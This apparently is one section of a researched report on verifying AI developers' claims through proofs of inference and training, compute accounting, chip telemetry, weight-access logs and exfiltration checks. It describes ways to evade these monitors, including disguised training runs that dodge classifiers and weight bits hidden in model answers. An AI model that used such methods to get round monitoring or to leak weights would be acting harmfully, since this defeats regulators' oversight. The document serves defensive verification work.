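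Checking a computation can take far less work than redoing it. Matrix multiplication, which is most of what a language model does, is a simple example. Suppose someone claims that W × X = Y, where each is a table of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers. Redoing the multiplication takes about 10^12 steps. Instead, the checker can pick a random list r of 10,000 numbers and compare Y × r with W × (X × r), which takes about 3 × 10^8 steps. If any entry of Y is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Proof systems apply similar random tests to numbers that the checker can't see. One common method, sumcheck, reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds of questions, so a sum of a billion terms needs only 30 rounds.

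The extra computation falls on the prover. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the prover has to translate the model into exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are not built for, and account for every intermediate value. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-weight model and another 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would therefore take 18 days, but that assumes a separate proof for every new token, and newer systems can prove a whole answer at once.

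Three proving systems appeared in late 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve in November. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for open models. Lim and Yong's Sampled Layerwise Proofs proves only a selection of parts.

| System | Model size | Work proved | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
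|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s on one A100 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one Blackwell GPU | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 1,024-token request | About 9 s on one H100, in batches | Yes |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of one run | 1,259 s on a CPU server | No |

FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. That is too much for every request, but with sampling, only some requests need proofs. At FlashProve's measured speed of about 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about eight hours. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

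FlashProve doesn't yet solve the regulator's problem. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, while the average prompt in the usage data Cankaya cites has about 5,400. By default, it also checks only one token per request. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the proof does not hide the model's architecture and that the time taken to produce it could leak information about the weights.

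A more basic limitation is that these proofs cover only a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version picks the same top token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions, and the version Lim and Yong used for a smaller model does so at about 85%. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every token. The developer therefore can't use FlashProve to show that last month's ordinary answers were exactly what the approved model should have written. It would have to serve customers the whole-number version from the start, and persuade them and the regulator that this version is as good and as safe as the original.

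Sable is useful mainly for open models because each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but has to renew its commitment after about 16 million requests, a limit that the design for *FlashProve-Next* would remove. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a kind of spot check that takes much less computation. It reports committing to a whole run of a 7-billion-weight model in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds for its proof, but each proof in the spot check discloses some of the weights.

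Cankaya's system draft uses replay on isolated machines but would replace it with zero-knowledge proofs if they mature. For inference, this replacement now looks realistic within a few years.

### Can anyone prove a frontier training run?

Proofs of training are much further behind. For fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model, Xia and colleagues report two to four minutes of proving per step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for its own system. A frontier training run has a great many steps, and each changes all the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on text the auditor picks, which takes about 131 seconds for 13 billion weights and 512 tokens. This proof doesn't establish which data or how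 much computing went into the model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues nevertheless argue that a proof for a whole frontier run is possible, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready about 36 months after their paper of June 2026. They would not prove every operation. Their protocol works like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the procedure, the data and the starting weights.
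2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step, one of its results and some random entries in that result.
4. The developer loads the saved weights, repeats the step on its own GPUs and feeds the numbers into a proof program.
5. The program proves that the numbers match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic behind the chosen entries is right, without revealing them.

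The proof would cover the rounded arithmetic that the GPUs performed, so there would be no separate whole-number model. The savings come from checking only a random sample of entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has only about a 10^-20 chance of missing all of them. An error in one entry per million would almost always go undetected, though it isn't obvious what a cheater would gain from it. Each proof could also carry a running total of the FLOP used so far and would fail if the total passed an agreed limit.

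They estimate that training a model of 405 billion weights would slow by about 2 to 10%, whereas Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training some 500,000 times more expensive. The argument against the older figure is convincing, because that figure assumed that everything would be proved. But the new figure is an extrapolation. Most of the slowdown comes from making training repeatable, and that part is based on the test on eight chips. The estimate also excludes setups that split layers across chips.

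The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now rely on heavily, as well as training across several data centres and traffic inside a server. The taps it needs do not exist as finished products, and neither does a method for matching their records to the numbers in the model.

The word "possible" in the paper's title means that its authors know of no fundamental obstacle, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to change each weight. They write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for even a million weights. They presumably mean a proof in the GPUs' own arithmetic, since they also describe earlier proofs of training done in whole numbers. If such a proof is infeasible, they say, the protocol will need a new design.

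## Accounting for all the compute

Re-running samples cannot reveal work that the developer never recorded. To rule out a secret training run, the verifier also has to find out how much computation the chips could have done and check that the declared work accounts for all of it. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. If the confirmed work used the chips' full capacity for the whole month, the developer could not have run anything else on them.

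### The balance

The verifier tries to fill in one equation:

capacity = declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder.

Suppose each of the developer's ten thousand chips can perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second. Thirty days are about 2.6 × 10^6 seconds, so the cluster can perform at most 10^4 × 10^15 × 2.6 × 10^6 = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. If the verifier's estimate of the share of this capacity the developer used is off by five percentage points, 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of secret work could go undetected.

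How much hidden compute matters depends on the rule. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer hiding 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a month would need almost eight months to reach that threshold. It would need more than six years to reach 10^26, the American reporting threshold until January 2025. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a strict limit of 10^24, which the developer would reach in only 23 days.

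No real job runs at a chip's full rated speed, however. The developer's chips sustain about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 40% of the maximum, because their arithmetic circuits spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Comparing declared FLOP with the chips' maximum would therefore leave 60% of the capacity unexplained even if the developer were honest. The verifier has to convert the declared work into chip time, which requires knowing how efficiently the chips ran.

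### Unknown efficiency

This is difficult because, as Baker and colleagues note, the share of a chip's rated speed that a job achieves ranges from below 1% to around 90%. The simplest of their three methods assumes that the developer ran its declared work efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (rated operations per hour × efficiency).

The developer's cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the regulator has confirmed 10^25 FLOP of declared work. At 40% efficiency this takes 6.9 million chip-hours, and the developer reports the other 0.3 million as idle time for repairs, so the total matches the cluster's capacity. But if the developer's engineers have reached 50% without disclosing it, the declared work took only 5.6 million chip-hours. That frees about 1.4 million, enough for 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of secret training.

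Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume an efficiency close to the best anyone can achieve. But if the verifier assumes 50% and an honest developer reaches only 40%, the developer cannot account for 1.4 million chip-hours. The verifier could help the developer reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with payment. Between rival states, this would transfer some technology, but only a limited amount, since training runs already commonly reach about 50%.

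Re-execution may narrow the uncertainty. Cankaya suggests using it to work out how heavily a confirmed job occupied the chips. The verifier would then simulate the cluster's memory and arithmetic and compare the result with the number of tokens the cluster produced.

Inference is harder to account for than training. When a model writes an answer, the chip is limited mainly by how fast it can fetch data from memory, so much of its arithmetic capacity may go unused. The hidden requests that Cankaya warns about, which exact replay does not always expose, could use that spare capacity. They might barely lengthen a declared job, and the chip-hours would still add up.

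### Duplicated work and non-AI work

Repeated operations also distort the accounting. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. A training step runs data forward through the model, then works backward to find how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do about four units of work, of which only about three are unique.

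Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOP, which include only unique operations, from hardware FLOP, which also include repeated ones. The verifier has to use the same measure for declared and measured work, or an honest developer will seem to have done a third more work than it declared.

A dishonest developer could also declare the same job twice. Both entries would pass re-execution, and the second would hide compute used for secret work. Baker and colleagues treat catching duplicates as part of checking declared work, so the verifier has to remove them before adding up the declared compute.

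AI chips can also run physics simulations, render video or mine cryptocurrency, and re-running a model would not verify any of these. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer move such work to ordinary processors or, where possible, do the same task with a neural network. Otherwise the two sides could agree on a special check for each kind of work, classify the work from its code or data traffic, or let inspectors look at it if it isn't sensitive.

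### Counting on the chip

The verifier would not need to estimate efficiency if each chip reliably counted its own operations. Today's chips can't be trusted to do this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) points out that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

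In the FlexHEG design, the guarantee processor beside each chip would count operations from the instructions and data it monitors, and sign the total. Petrie and Aarne use a training run spread over many chips as their worked example.

Adding up counts from different chips can count the same work more than once. Suppose two chips have each done 10^20 FLOP for the same run. If each adds the other's total to its own whenever they exchange results, both will report 2 × 10^20 after the first exchange and 4 × 10^20 after the second, even if neither has done any more work. A correct count keeps a separate subtotal for each chip and adds each subtotal once. It must also record which run the work belonged to, or the developer could split one large run into several that each stay below a threshold.

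No one has measured this method's accuracy, because FlexHEG is still a design. Even a perfect count would include recomputed operations, so it could differ from an honest declaration until the developer explained them.

### Power meters

An external meter is easier to add to existing machines. In the second method of Baker and colleagues, the verifier measures the power P that the chips draw, estimates how many operations they perform per joule of energy, e, and adds up the product over time:

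operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt.

A chip that draws 500 watts and performs 8 × 10^11 operations per joule does 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The power is easy to measure, but the operations per joule depend on the number format, the clock speed, the cooling and how much data the chip moves to and from memory. The weather may also matter, since Meta found that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think that a model could closely predict the relationship between power and operations for a given kind of work, but they list building one as an open research problem.

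If the verifier does not know what kind of work a server did, a measurement may fit several amounts of compute, and a cheating developer could declare the lowest. Suppose a power reading means that server 1 did either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, while server 2 did either 200 units of training or 100 of inference. The developer declares 100 units of training on server 1 and 100 of inference on server 2. It actually did 200 units of inference on server 1 and 200 of training on server 2, so half its work is hidden. Baker and colleagues would counter this by accepting only declarations that assign work to servers efficiently.

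Recomputation is a problem here too, because the meter also registers the energy used for repeated operations. If the verifier allows four hardware operations for every three unique ones, a developer that avoids recomputation could hide a quarter of its measured work. Banning recomputation would prevent this but make training considerably less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so the method suits inference better than training.

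A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole building, but they also count the power used by cooling and ordinary processors, which the verifier then has to subtract. Measuring each chip separately is more precise but may require new parts inside thousands of servers. Inspectors also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

### Telling training from inference

Baker and colleagues' third method uses the pattern of a chip's activity instead of a count of its operations. The verifier counts the hours each chip was active and accepts the hours in which the chip's physical signature, such as its power draw over time, matches that of confirmed work.

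Two experiments tested whether such signatures can at least distinguish training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that NVIDIA GPUs already produce, such as temperature, power draw, memory use and clock speed. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a GPU's power cables, where the operator's software can't alter the readings. Both experiments classified the recordings with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees.

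| | Built-in readings | External probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Nine readings, once a second | Electric current, about ten million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at a time | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, including 421 of disguised training | 930 ordinary recordings and 680 of disguised training |
| Output | Training or not | Training, inference or non-AI work |
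| Length of each sample | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% on ordinary recordings |

Training is recognisable partly by its energy use, because it takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass alone on the same amount of text. The probe also detects weight updates, during which the chip's power draw dips briefly, probably because moving numbers in and out of memory limits the speed of this step.

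The classifiers transferred fairly well to new cases. Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, and it was right at least 99.4% of the time on undisguised work. However, a classifier trained only on one consumer card often did worse than random guessing on data-centre chips. Gargiulo and Kulp tested theirs on AI models that were not in its training data. It was still about 95% accurate with a 256th of the original readings, so a much slower and presumably cheaper recorder might be enough.

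### Disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also invented 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip's clock, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with large amounts of inference, and retrained the classifier after each round. To simulate a regulator encountering a new disguise, they left one family at a time out of the training data. The classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average, or 92.2% when they included attacks designed using a copy of the classifier.

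One of those attacks trained for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second samples, so that training took up less than half of each. Another ran the classifier alongside the secret job and switched to other work whenever the classifier seemed likely to flag the job. Such attacks evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time, but retraining it made them ineffective.

Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect in both experiments. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the model's other weights unchanged, so the update is very short, and dilution surrounds it with decoy inference. When this disguise was new to the classifier, it detected the disguise from the built-in readings only 43% of the time. The external probe's detection rate was 48 to 88%, and at least 98% after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the dip in power. The rule also produced some extra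 false alarms on recordings they had not used to tune it.

A frontier model needs far more than one GPU, so the results for several GPUs working together are more relevant. In those tests, Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, because the traffic between GPUs provides more clues. They argue that disguising training is uneconomic at frontier scale, but that argument is less convincing for a strict treaty. In the probe experiment, disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. Even if the developer's whole cluster lost 69% of its speed, it could still do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of secret training in a month, three times the draft treaty's limit.

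Honest work can also cause false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. If the developer's cluster did nothing but inference all month, that rate would make about 220,000 chip-hours look like training, enough for 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The regulator could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

The probe experiment probably understates this problem. Its inference recordings show the model processing prompts but not writing answers. Memory speed limits answer writing as well as the weight update, so a busy chatbot service might produce similar patterns. Gargiulo and Kulp also ensured that every training recording contained a complete update. If a large run updated its weights only every ten seconds, a five-second recording would often not contain one.

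The two methods require different kinds of trust. An operator could forge the built-in readings or replay old ones from an approved job, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware collects and signs them. The probe doesn't depend on that hardware, but someone has to install the probe and probably guard it continuously. Neither experiment rules out the possibility, raised by Baker and colleagues, that a developer could fit declared work into fewer chip-hours while keeping its usual signature, and use the time saved for something else.

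### Testing idle chips

The developer may also falsely claim that chips are idle, which a verifier can test by giving them work. Monfared and colleagues designed timed puzzles for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the GPU uses it to build and solve a puzzle, and the verifier checks the answer and how long it took. If a secret job is already using the chip, the answer should arrive late.

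One puzzle is a large matrix multiplication, which occupies the circuits that do most AI arithmetic and takes little compute to check. Another is a long chain of steps where each step needs the result of the one before, so adding chips does not speed it up. The verifier averages the times over many rounds and compares the average with an agreed limit.

Monfared and colleagues present these measurements as statistical indicators, not proof. Legitimate customers' work can also slow a chip down, and some of the puzzles use a lot of power. A cheater could pause the secret job whenever a puzzle arrived, so the verifier would have to send puzzles unpredictably, and often enough that pausing for them would substantially slow the secret job.

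### Filling the memory

A secret training run also needs memory for its weights and intermediate results. In a memory challenge, the verifier picks a random location in memory, asks for the data the developer claims to hold there, and times the reply. Cankaya describes a stronger version that also wipes the memory. The verifier fills all of it with incompressible random noise, then asks for random pieces of the noise. If the developer has kept back a tenth of the memory for a secret model, each request has a one in ten chance of hitting a missing piece, and 44 requests have a 99% chance of hitting at least one.

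The developer could store the missing noise elsewhere, but fetching it takes time. Local memory responds in roughly 0.1 microseconds, another server's memory in 1 to 2 microseconds, and a very fast disk in about 3 microseconds. On a well-tuned connection, timing normally varies little enough that these differences are detectable. But Cankaya knows of no one who has shown that they can tell over a network which of two servers holds the data. Most existing methods need a probe right next to the memory, and a probe for every server would be expensive. Amodo Design has run early wiping experiments.

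Wiping the working memory of a group of servers interrupts normal service for tens of minutes, or for hours if their disks are wiped too. A wipe would also destroy a secret run's progress unless the developer had got a copy past the network taps and saved it outside the group. If a five-point error leaves room for 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a month, a full wipe every week would limit a secret run without such a copy to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That assumes the wipe erases everything, but according to Cankaya, spare flash storage that nobody can erase is an unsolved problem.

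## Weight-access logs

Even if a developer accounts for every hour of its chips' time, someone can copy the model's weights and run them on other machines, beyond the reach of any check on the developer's cluster. A regulator, or a state whose rival has promised to lock away a dangerous model, may therefore want evidence of who had access to the weights. The natural starting point is a weight-access log, a record of each time a person or program decrypted, loaded, copied or moved the weights.

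RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five security levels for AI developers, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Even SL1 requires a log of which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, the developer must keep its records in a system that accepts new entries but no edits. These records also cover changes to any code that can access the weights and to settings that affect the weights' security. Without a record of these changes, an employee could change a permission and then take the weights in what looks like a routine access.

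An entry that an outsider could check would hold roughly the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 6,204, Sunday, 02:10 |
| Which weights | Hash of the approved model's weights |
| Action | Load into memory |
| From and to | Storage server 3 to inference machine 412 |
| Machine and program | Attestation report with the program's hash |
| Who asked | A staff account, or an automatic restart |
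| Who approved | Two staff accounts, where the action needs approval |
| Reason | Repair ticket 7,731 |
| Outcome | Allowed, refused or failed |

Refused requests belong in the log too, because a run of them may be the first sign of an attempted theft.

An outsider can test whether anyone altered the entries in a weight-access log, whether any access is missing, and whether the recorded accesses were legitimate. These are separate claims, because a log that nobody altered may still omit an important access, and a theft recorded in a complete log may look like maintenance.

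### Has anyone altered the entries?

A Merkle tree lets the regulator check one log entry without having the whole log. The regulator would need the whole log if the developer instead sent a single hash of it every night. To build the tree, the developer hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, called the root. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose forged website certificates.

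Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so suppose that combining x and y gives the last two digits of 2x + 3y. On Monday the log has four entries, A to D, whose hashes are 12, 7, 30 and 21:

```
            59
         /      \
       45        23
      /  \      /  \
    12    7   30    21
     A    B    C     D
```

The developer gives the regulator the root, 59. Months later the regulator wants to know whether entry C was in Monday's log. The developer shows it C and two hashes, 21 and 45. The regulator hashes C and gets 30, combines 30 with 21 to get 23, and combines 45 with 23 to get 59. That matches the root, so the regulator knows C was in the log without having seen A, B or D. For a log of a million entries, this kind of proof, called an inclusion proof, takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

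On Tuesday the developer adds entries E and F, whose hashes are 8 and 14. These combine to 58, and combining 59 with 58 gives a new root, 92. The developer sends the regulator 92 and 58. The regulator combines the 59 it already holds with 58 and also gets 92, which shows that Tuesday's log still contains Monday's log unchanged. This is a consistency proof. (For some log sizes it takes a few more hashes.)

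If the developer had secretly altered B so that its hash became 9, the new root would be 16, and the developer would need a number that combines with 59 to give 16. Under this toy rule 66 works, but with SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find such a number.

Log entries are vulnerable until a root that covers them has been sent off-site. If roots are sent nightly, an intruder has up to a day to delete an entry, so the developer should send roots every few minutes. A dishonest developer could also keep two logs and give the regulator a root from one and a foreign government a root from the other. The regulator and the foreign government can expose this by comparing roots.

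*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) suggests one Merkle tree for model versions and another for inference records. Every system that refers to an entry would keep its own copy of the hash and periodically check that the entry is still in the tree. To alter past entries, an attacker would then have to break into many systems at once.

### Is any access missing?

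A Merkle tree cannot reveal an access that nobody recorded. The remedy is to make the entry a condition of the access. In attested key release, this works as follows:

1. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form. A separate key server holds the key that decrypts them.
2. A machine that needs the weights sends the key server an attestation report and a public key that it has just created in its protected memory.
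3. The key server checks that the report describes an approved machine running an approved program. For a sensitive request, such as a copy for another site, it also waits for two people to approve.
4. The key server sends an entry to the log and waits for a signed receipt.
5. It encrypts the decryption key so that only the requesting machine can open it, and sends it.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, and the key server logs the outcome.

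If the log is down, nobody can get a key to the weights. This keeps the log complete, but a broken log could stop the developer from restarting its service, so operators will want an emergency key. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, some people in operations or legal departments have "break glass" access to all the relevant keys. A verifier has to know about every such key, because each one gives access to the weights without creating a log entry. The developer could keep an emergency key in a sealed container, so that inspectors would notice if anyone had used it.

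The developer could also alter its own key server to skip the log. To prevent this, the developer and the regulator could each hold half of the key, with neither half usable alone. Every decryption would then need the regulator's device, which could write its own log entry. But as with FlexHEG's updates, the regulator could then shut the service down by withholding its half, and a state would be unlikely to give a rival that power.

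Outsiders may need to check a log entry long after the machine that made it has restarted. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a system that could help, which issues certificates about confidential data and models. A protected program creates a pair of keys when it starts, puts the public key in its attestation report and signs its results with the private key. Anyone with the report can check the signature, even after the program has shut down. Akkus and Rimac assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware, which is a weak assumption when the party being checked owns it.

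Two-person approval makes theft harder for a lone employee, who would need an accomplice. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights, and that at least two people approve each change to sensitive code. It also says nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for example by forcing a change through or opening the files directly. Two-person approval achieves much less between rival states, because both approvers work for the prover.

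### Outside the gate

Even a well-built gate covers only the copies of the weights behind it. Weights are unencrypted in the training cluster's memory at first, so the gate has to be in place before the developer saves the first checkpoint. Copies made before then may already be elsewhere. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND accepts that untracked copies may exist at SL2 and asks the developer either to prevent them or to search its network for them regularly.

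Someone could also steal the weights from a backup. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a person who copies an encrypted backup only needs to steal a small key to decrypt it. The backup system may be less well guarded than the servers, and copying an encrypted file may not look like access to the weights. A complete log therefore has to include the encrypted copies and every use or export of their keys.

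The gate also cannot track the weights after it releases the key. A machine may hold them in memory for weeks, answer millions of requests and pass them to another machine, with only one entry in the log. Reviewers need to read the approved program closely, because a function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but repeated calls can return all of them.

Verifiers can look for missing entries by comparing the log with records from other equipment. Suppose a power cut restarts all 1,250 of the developer's eight-chip machines, and taps on the storage network show 1,250 loads of the model, but the log has only 1,240. Either ten machines got the weights in a way that bypassed the log, or the log failed. Verifiers can also send in testers to try to reach the weights without leaving an entry. At SL3, RAND calls for a well-funded outside team to attack the system with employee credentials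 and knowledge of its design, and that team could run this test.

A weight-access log would not track the knowledge needed to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of this knowledge can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen.

### Were the accesses legitimate?

The example entry in the table shows someone loading the weights onto machine 412 at 02:10 on a Sunday. An engineer repairing a failed server and an engineer stealing the model could produce the same entry. A reviewer has to find out whether the engineer was on call, the machine had failed, someone opened the repair ticket before the access, and the machine went back to serving customers afterward.

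Nobody could do this for every entry. If each of the 1,250 machines loads the weights once a day, the log grows by 37,500 entries a month. Software can clear nearly all of them by checking that a known machine loaded an approved program after an expected restart. People can then review the rest, which will mostly be accesses by staff.

Some rules cap the number of people in each job role, and exceeding a cap is a violation whatever the reason. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. A regulator can check these caps using role codes, such as "copier 7", without learning anyone's name.

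Research access is harder to judge because much of the software that researchers use to debug models or study how they work inside gives them full access to the weights. The log would accurately show an approved researcher starting an approved session, but the researcher could still copy all the weights during it. The reviewer would need a record of what data left the session, or the developer would have to restrict what could leave.

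Logs also can't establish who was using an account. RAND describes how the hackers behind the SolarWinds breach forged Microsoft login tokens, and how a thief got into LastPass by recording an employee's keystrokes. A log of such a theft would name an honest employee. Spies can also recruit real employees under false pretences. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hand over files to slow it down. That employee would have the right role and could give a plausible reason for the access. Colleagues sometimes detect such threats better than logs do. According to a US Defense Department report that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data.

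### Limits on outgoing traffic

Because any of these controls can fail, a verifier will also want evidence that the weights did not leave the building. The size of the weights helps because large files take a long time to send. One terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, and longer over a slower line.

| Outgoing rate | Time to send 1 TB | Time to send 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
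| 30 gigabits per second | 4.4 minutes | 27 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 25 years |

The last column is there because a thief may not need the full terabyte. A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight still works fairly well, and part of a mixture-of-experts model may be dangerous by itself. RAND advises developers to assume the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size.

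For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests a server that accepts any input but releases only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND also suggests giving each researcher a monthly allowance of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte, but 50 accounts together would need only 20 months, or two months for 100 gigabytes. A thief who controlled all 50 could take 60% of a terabyte in a year, while RAND's target is less than 1%. The verifier should therefore check the limit on the total as well as the limit per person.

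Limits on traffic do not protect keys. Sending a 256-bit key at one kilobit per second takes about a quarter of a second, and a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to decrypt it. The developer can send legitimate copies of the weights out on encrypted disks, as long as each disk has its own log entry and two people approve it.

A strict limit on outbound traffic is impossible where the model serves customers, because the cluster's ordinary traffic of 30 gigabits per second could carry a terabyte in less than five minutes. The verifier therefore has to establish that the traffic consists of the model's answers.

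### Looking for weights hidden in answers

Rinberg and colleagues consider a thief who controls the inference servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers (steganography). An accomplice poses as a customer, collects the answers and reassembles the pieces. With 10,000 compromised servers, each would have to leak only a ten-thousandth of the model.

In one proposed defence, a gateway logs each prompt and answer with the model version, code version and random seed. A separate verification server re-runs randomly chosen records on a trusted copy of the model. Because the seed is known, a careful thief can hide data only at the few positions where rounding noise leaves more than one acceptable token. A choice between two acceptable tokens carries one bit, and a choice among eight carries three. If 2% of positions offer two tokens and the rest only one, a 500-token answer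 can hide ten bits.

The verification server estimates how likely an honest run was to produce each token, using Token-DiFR, which can also expose a substituted model. For the largest model tested, this estimate gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test. The server marks an unlikely token as suspicious if it was among the model's top few candidates before any random choice, and as dangerous if it was not. With a cut-off at the top eight, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits of information, compared with about 16 for an unrestricted token.

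The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, two Llama and two Qwen, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could get less than 0.5% as much information past the detector as unrestricted text could carry, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. A service that sends out a terabyte a day could leak a one-terabyte model in about a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it, by which time the model might be out of date.

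The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. If errors occur independently across tokens, an honest 500-token answer would contain at least one false alarm about 99% of the time at a 1% rate and about 5% of the time at 0.01%. At either rate, a single flagged token proves little, so the verifier has to collect many. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, the verifier would need to sample 12,460 messages to have a 99% chance of including at least 100 that do.

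The factor of 200 also somewhat overstates the method's benefit. It assumes that, without the check, a thief could fill every answer with arbitrary tokens, which a simple gibberish filter would already stop. Commercial services may also be noisier than the test machines, and more variation between answers gives a thief more room to hide data. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with a fixed seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times, the answers split at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own equipment.

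The delay depends on how much text the service produces. Half a percent of 16 bits is 0.08 bits per token, close to the leak rate Cankaya and colleagues estimated for their network gateway. At that rate, a thief who controlled the developer's whole cluster at its busiest could take 100 gigabytes in six days. That would give a security team time to react, but the stolen model would still be current.

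Rinberg and colleagues aim to protect an honest company from an intruder, so they assume that the gateway logs everything, that the verification server is honest, that the thief cannot choose the seeds and that no side channel exists. A regulator or rival state that suspects the company itself can't rely on these assumptions. A company that chooses the seeds can hide data in that choice while every token passes the test, so the two sides would have to generate the seeds together. The company could also carry the weights out on a disk. The method does not address distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers without needing its weights.

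### What developers disclose

Developers publish some information about their controls. Anthropic limits outgoing traffic to make theft of its weights harder, according to Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works there. They cite the company's May 2025 announcement, which also describes two-person authorisation for access to weights. The announcement discloses these controls but doesn't include a log that outsiders could check.

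Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside assurance about security comes mainly from general certificates such as ISO and SOC 2. They found little evidence that outside checks covered developers' organisational controls as a whole. The certificates are useful evidence that a company manages access sensibly, but they rest on periodic audits that sample past records, not on continuous monitoring of the weights. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers' own auditors examine access controls, logging and weight protection, perhaps continuously. These auditors would report to the company's board, so a regulator would still need its own way to check their work.

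Auditors also need a specific standard to audit against. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to write one in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for data centres at the highest of the five levels.

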